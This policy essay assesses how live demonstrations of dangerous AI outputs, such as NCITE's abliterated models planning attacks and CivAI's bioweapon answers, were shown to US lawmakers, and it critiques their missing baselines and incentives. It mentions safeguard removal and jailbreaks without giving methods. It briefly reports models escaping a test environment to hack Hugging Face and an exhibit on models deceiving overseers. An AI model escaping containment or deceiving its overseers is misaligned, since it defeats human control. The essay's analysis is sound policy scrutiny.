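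The box showed officials that someone could obtain the materials as well as the instructions. But Esvelt is an expert, so the box couldn't show how far a novice would get. Meanwhile, Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, was running controlled experiments, which are better suited to that question. He described this work to the Senate that December (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*).

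The other episode took place at the Senate's closed AI Insight Forum on 13 September 2023. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told senators that his engineers had got Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to explain how to make anthrax as a weapon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had come to say that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards (Zuckerberg, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*). He replied to Harris that a simple Google search gives the same information, and people laughed, according to Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, relaying a Politico report.

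Benzinga's claim that Zuckerberg "debunked" Harris's point is too strong. Finding a page about anthrax is much easier than finding complete and correct instructions, and nobody seems to have compared the two in front of the senators. But Harris left himself open to the reply by not bringing a comparison. If he had, the senators could have judged the point on evidence instead of on whose remark sounded better.

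### The case for showing instead of telling

Pedro Allende, the Department of Homeland Security's under secretary for science and technology, told NCITE that typing in an attack and seeing the answer is "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson." His department funds NCITE, but Representative Don Bacon's experience supports his claim. Bacon, whose district includes NCITE's headquarters, hadn't known that abliterated models existed until he saw one. GAO has published a written explainer on AI safeguards and how people get around them, but members of Congress receive far more documents than they can read.

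A demonstration also keeps people on one subject. At a House Oversight subcommittee's round-table discussion of AI and American power in April 2026, one member raised military use, energy consumption and the climate, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office.

Demonstrations are most convincing as evidence when they contradict something officials have been told. Hiregowdara described a meeting with senior staff of a congressional office that deals with national security. Two weeks earlier, an AI company's lobbyists had assured the staff that guardrails prevented dangerous answers, and CivAI then showed them a model giving one. A single counterexample disproves a claim that safeguards always work, provided the claim covered the model shown.

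Letting members type their own questions is another strength of NCITE's format, because answers are harder to stage when nobody has seen the questions in advance.

### Whether demonstrations change what officials believe

After the April session, committee members said it had given them new urgency about regulating AI, Axios reported. That is useful but weak evidence. The accounts from NCITE, CivAI and the Center for AI Policy describe how people reacted in the room, but they don't include measurements of what officials believed beforehand or still believed a month later.

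Research on other subjects suggests that plain information can also change policy. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and three colleagues told randomly selected Brazilian mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were ten percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The mayors had a cheap, specific policy that they could introduce themselves, whereas few members of Congress have such an option after watching a chatbot plan an attack.

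NCITE, for example, could test demonstrations in a similar way by showing its models to a random half of the offices that ask and sending the others a one-page summary first. A month later, it would ask both groups a few factual questions, such as whether a law on chatbots would affect models people have already downloaded. Comparing their answers would show whether the demonstration had taught people anything or only alarmed them.

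### Missing baselines

The main weakness of NCITE's April demonstration was its choice of comparison. The researchers asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebrations in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. This shows that someone had removed the safeguards, but not that the instructions were better than what a determined person could find online. The speed of Garbarino's answer has the same problem, since a kidnapper probably wouldn't need one so quickly.

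Anthropic describes trials it has run in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude. Nobody can run such a trial during a hearing, but a presenter can report the results of one.

CivAI had independent biologists check the instructions its models produced, and Hiregowdara says they found them "by and large correct". But correct instructions may not be enough to make a model dangerous, and Anthropic's trials had put Claude 3.5 Sonnet below the company's threshold for danger. In Gross's *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (2025), Hansen concedes that recreating a virus would still take many difficult steps, and that the models draw on public research papers.

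CivAI also estimates that AI has raised the number of people able to recreate a virus such as polio from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000. If that figure is right, a legislator would find it more useful than any transcript. Gross doesn't explain how CivAI calculated it.

Google told TIME that it couldn't verify CivAI's results because it hadn't been able to review the research, so about two dozen offices had seen a finding that one of the affected developers couldn't check. CivAI would have had a stronger case if it had first given the details to the developers and a government evaluator, then shown legislators the result and the evaluator's opinion.

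### Hand-picked results and vivid details

In a live demonstration, the presenter usually chooses the model, the question and the best of several attempts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave legislators a count instead. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the New York City Council in autumn 2026 that 8 in 10 of the chatbots it tested had helped to plan violent attacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The group's researchers still decided what counted as help. ASIS International quotes Ahmed as saying the requests should have met with "an immediate and total refusal", a stricter standard than whether the answers gave an attacker anything new. But a council can at least see from a count that the problem isn't confined to one product.

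Vivid details can also distract people from important ones. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. The staffer who asked the model whether to carry out the attack will probably remember its disturbing answer for years, even though that answer gave a would-be attacker no new ability.

People also retell demonstrations inaccurately. In April Garbarino said that one of NCITE's models had taken under three seconds to explain how to kidnap a lawmaker. In June Punchbowl News paraphrased him as saying that an unspecified model had taken 30 seconds. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) then presented the kidnapping plan as part of Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos. If these reports all describe the same answer, as they probably do, then within about two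 months the press had published the wrong time and the wrong company. Reporters could have checked these details against a written summary.

### What the hosts want

Everyone who arranges a demonstration has a motive. The Center for AI Policy said it was confident that its exhibition would "help motivate Congress to pass legislation". Troy mentioned a Defense Department award worth up to $200 million and an Anthropic product for classified work. NCITE depends on a ten-year agreement with Homeland Security that began in 2020, and its researchers expect their AI work to expand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate asked for donations when it reported Ahmed's testimony.

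None of this makes the demonstrations false. Anthropic told the committee about a limit of its own model, which a company interested only in impressing a customer might have left out. But members should know who is paying and be most careful when the presenter prefers the most frightening conclusion.

The committee that invites the presenter also has its own views. August Pfluger, who called the April session "very scary", was worried well before it. In November 2025 the House passed his *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would require Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorists use generative AI. The Senate hadn't voted on it by the following March, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*. That month he asked GAO to review the threat (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman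 Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats*, 2026). NCITE brought its laptops a month later, so its demonstration can't explain either step.

### Whether any law followed

No bill introduced in 2026 appears to cite one of these demonstrations. The clearest example of legislators responding to a real incident is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A real incident is harder to dismiss than a staged one because nobody can say the attack works only in a demonstration.

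Legislators can arrange a hearing more easily than they can pass a law, but a demonstration may not be the reason they hold one. Andy Ogles, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee's cyber subcommittee, told CyberScoop in May that he planned a hearing related to Mythos, though he had missed Anthropic's live demonstration that week.

Two weeks after the September exhibition, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). But on 29 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). The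 demonstrations may have added to the pressure for a law, but the leaders who controlled the timetable didn't give in to it.

Some of the presenters didn't ask legislators for a particular policy. NCITE's accounts of its two events name no specific remedy, and CivAI deliberately offers none. CivAI's founders want to give lawmakers a "foundational education" and leave the policy to them, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. This makes CivAI more credible as a teacher, but an alarmed legislator may then support whichever bill is most readily available.

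Troy recommended testing by public and private bodies, with the results reported. MAIA's team went furthest, proposing digital watermarks for synthetic voices and ways to verify callers, both of which fit the phone attack it had shown. For its other exhibit, on AI models that deceive their overseers, it wanted compulsory outside audits and proof of safety before a model is developed, which is much more for one demonstration to justify.

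Congress can also ask a public body for evidence, as Pfluger did when he wrote to GAO. GAO works for Congress and has no model to sell, so its findings should be easier to trust than a presenter's. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that researchers had got past the safeguards of four chatbots and obtained information that could help someone plan violence, according to Political Wire's *American AI Models Could Be Turned Against U.S* (2026). In a headline on the same page, MS NOW calls the testers "government regulators", but it is unclear whether their work was part of the review Pfluger requested.

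### A more honest version of the April session

NCITE could have made its April demonstration much more informative with a few days' preparation. A terrorism investigator from outside the centre could have written 20 planning questions about an invented public event. The event would need to be invented because the America 250 celebrations were real and only months away, so a good plan would have been dangerous in itself.

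The team would put each question to an abliterated model and to a person with a search engine and an hour to search. Two other investigators would grade the answers without knowing where they came from. If they found the model's answers useful on 14 questions and the searcher's on 12, members would learn that the model saves time but adds little else. If the searcher's answers were useful on only four, members would have good reason to worry. NCITE should show the results either way, including the questions the model answered confidently but wrongly.

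Members could still type in their own questions, which is the part they remember. The presenters would begin by saying who funds the centre. They would show only short extracts of dangerous answers, keep the models' names hidden and let nobody take copies. They would give everyone a page to take away with the 20 results, the test date and a statement that nobody had tried to carry out any of the plans.

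The page should also propose a remedy that addresses the weakness. After the session, Pfluger said that "guardrails need to be attached" to AI. But someone had already removed the guardrails from the models he had just used, and a law requiring guardrails wouldn't restore them. NCITE could instead have asked Congress to make developers test each open-weight model with its refusals disabled before deciding whether to release it.
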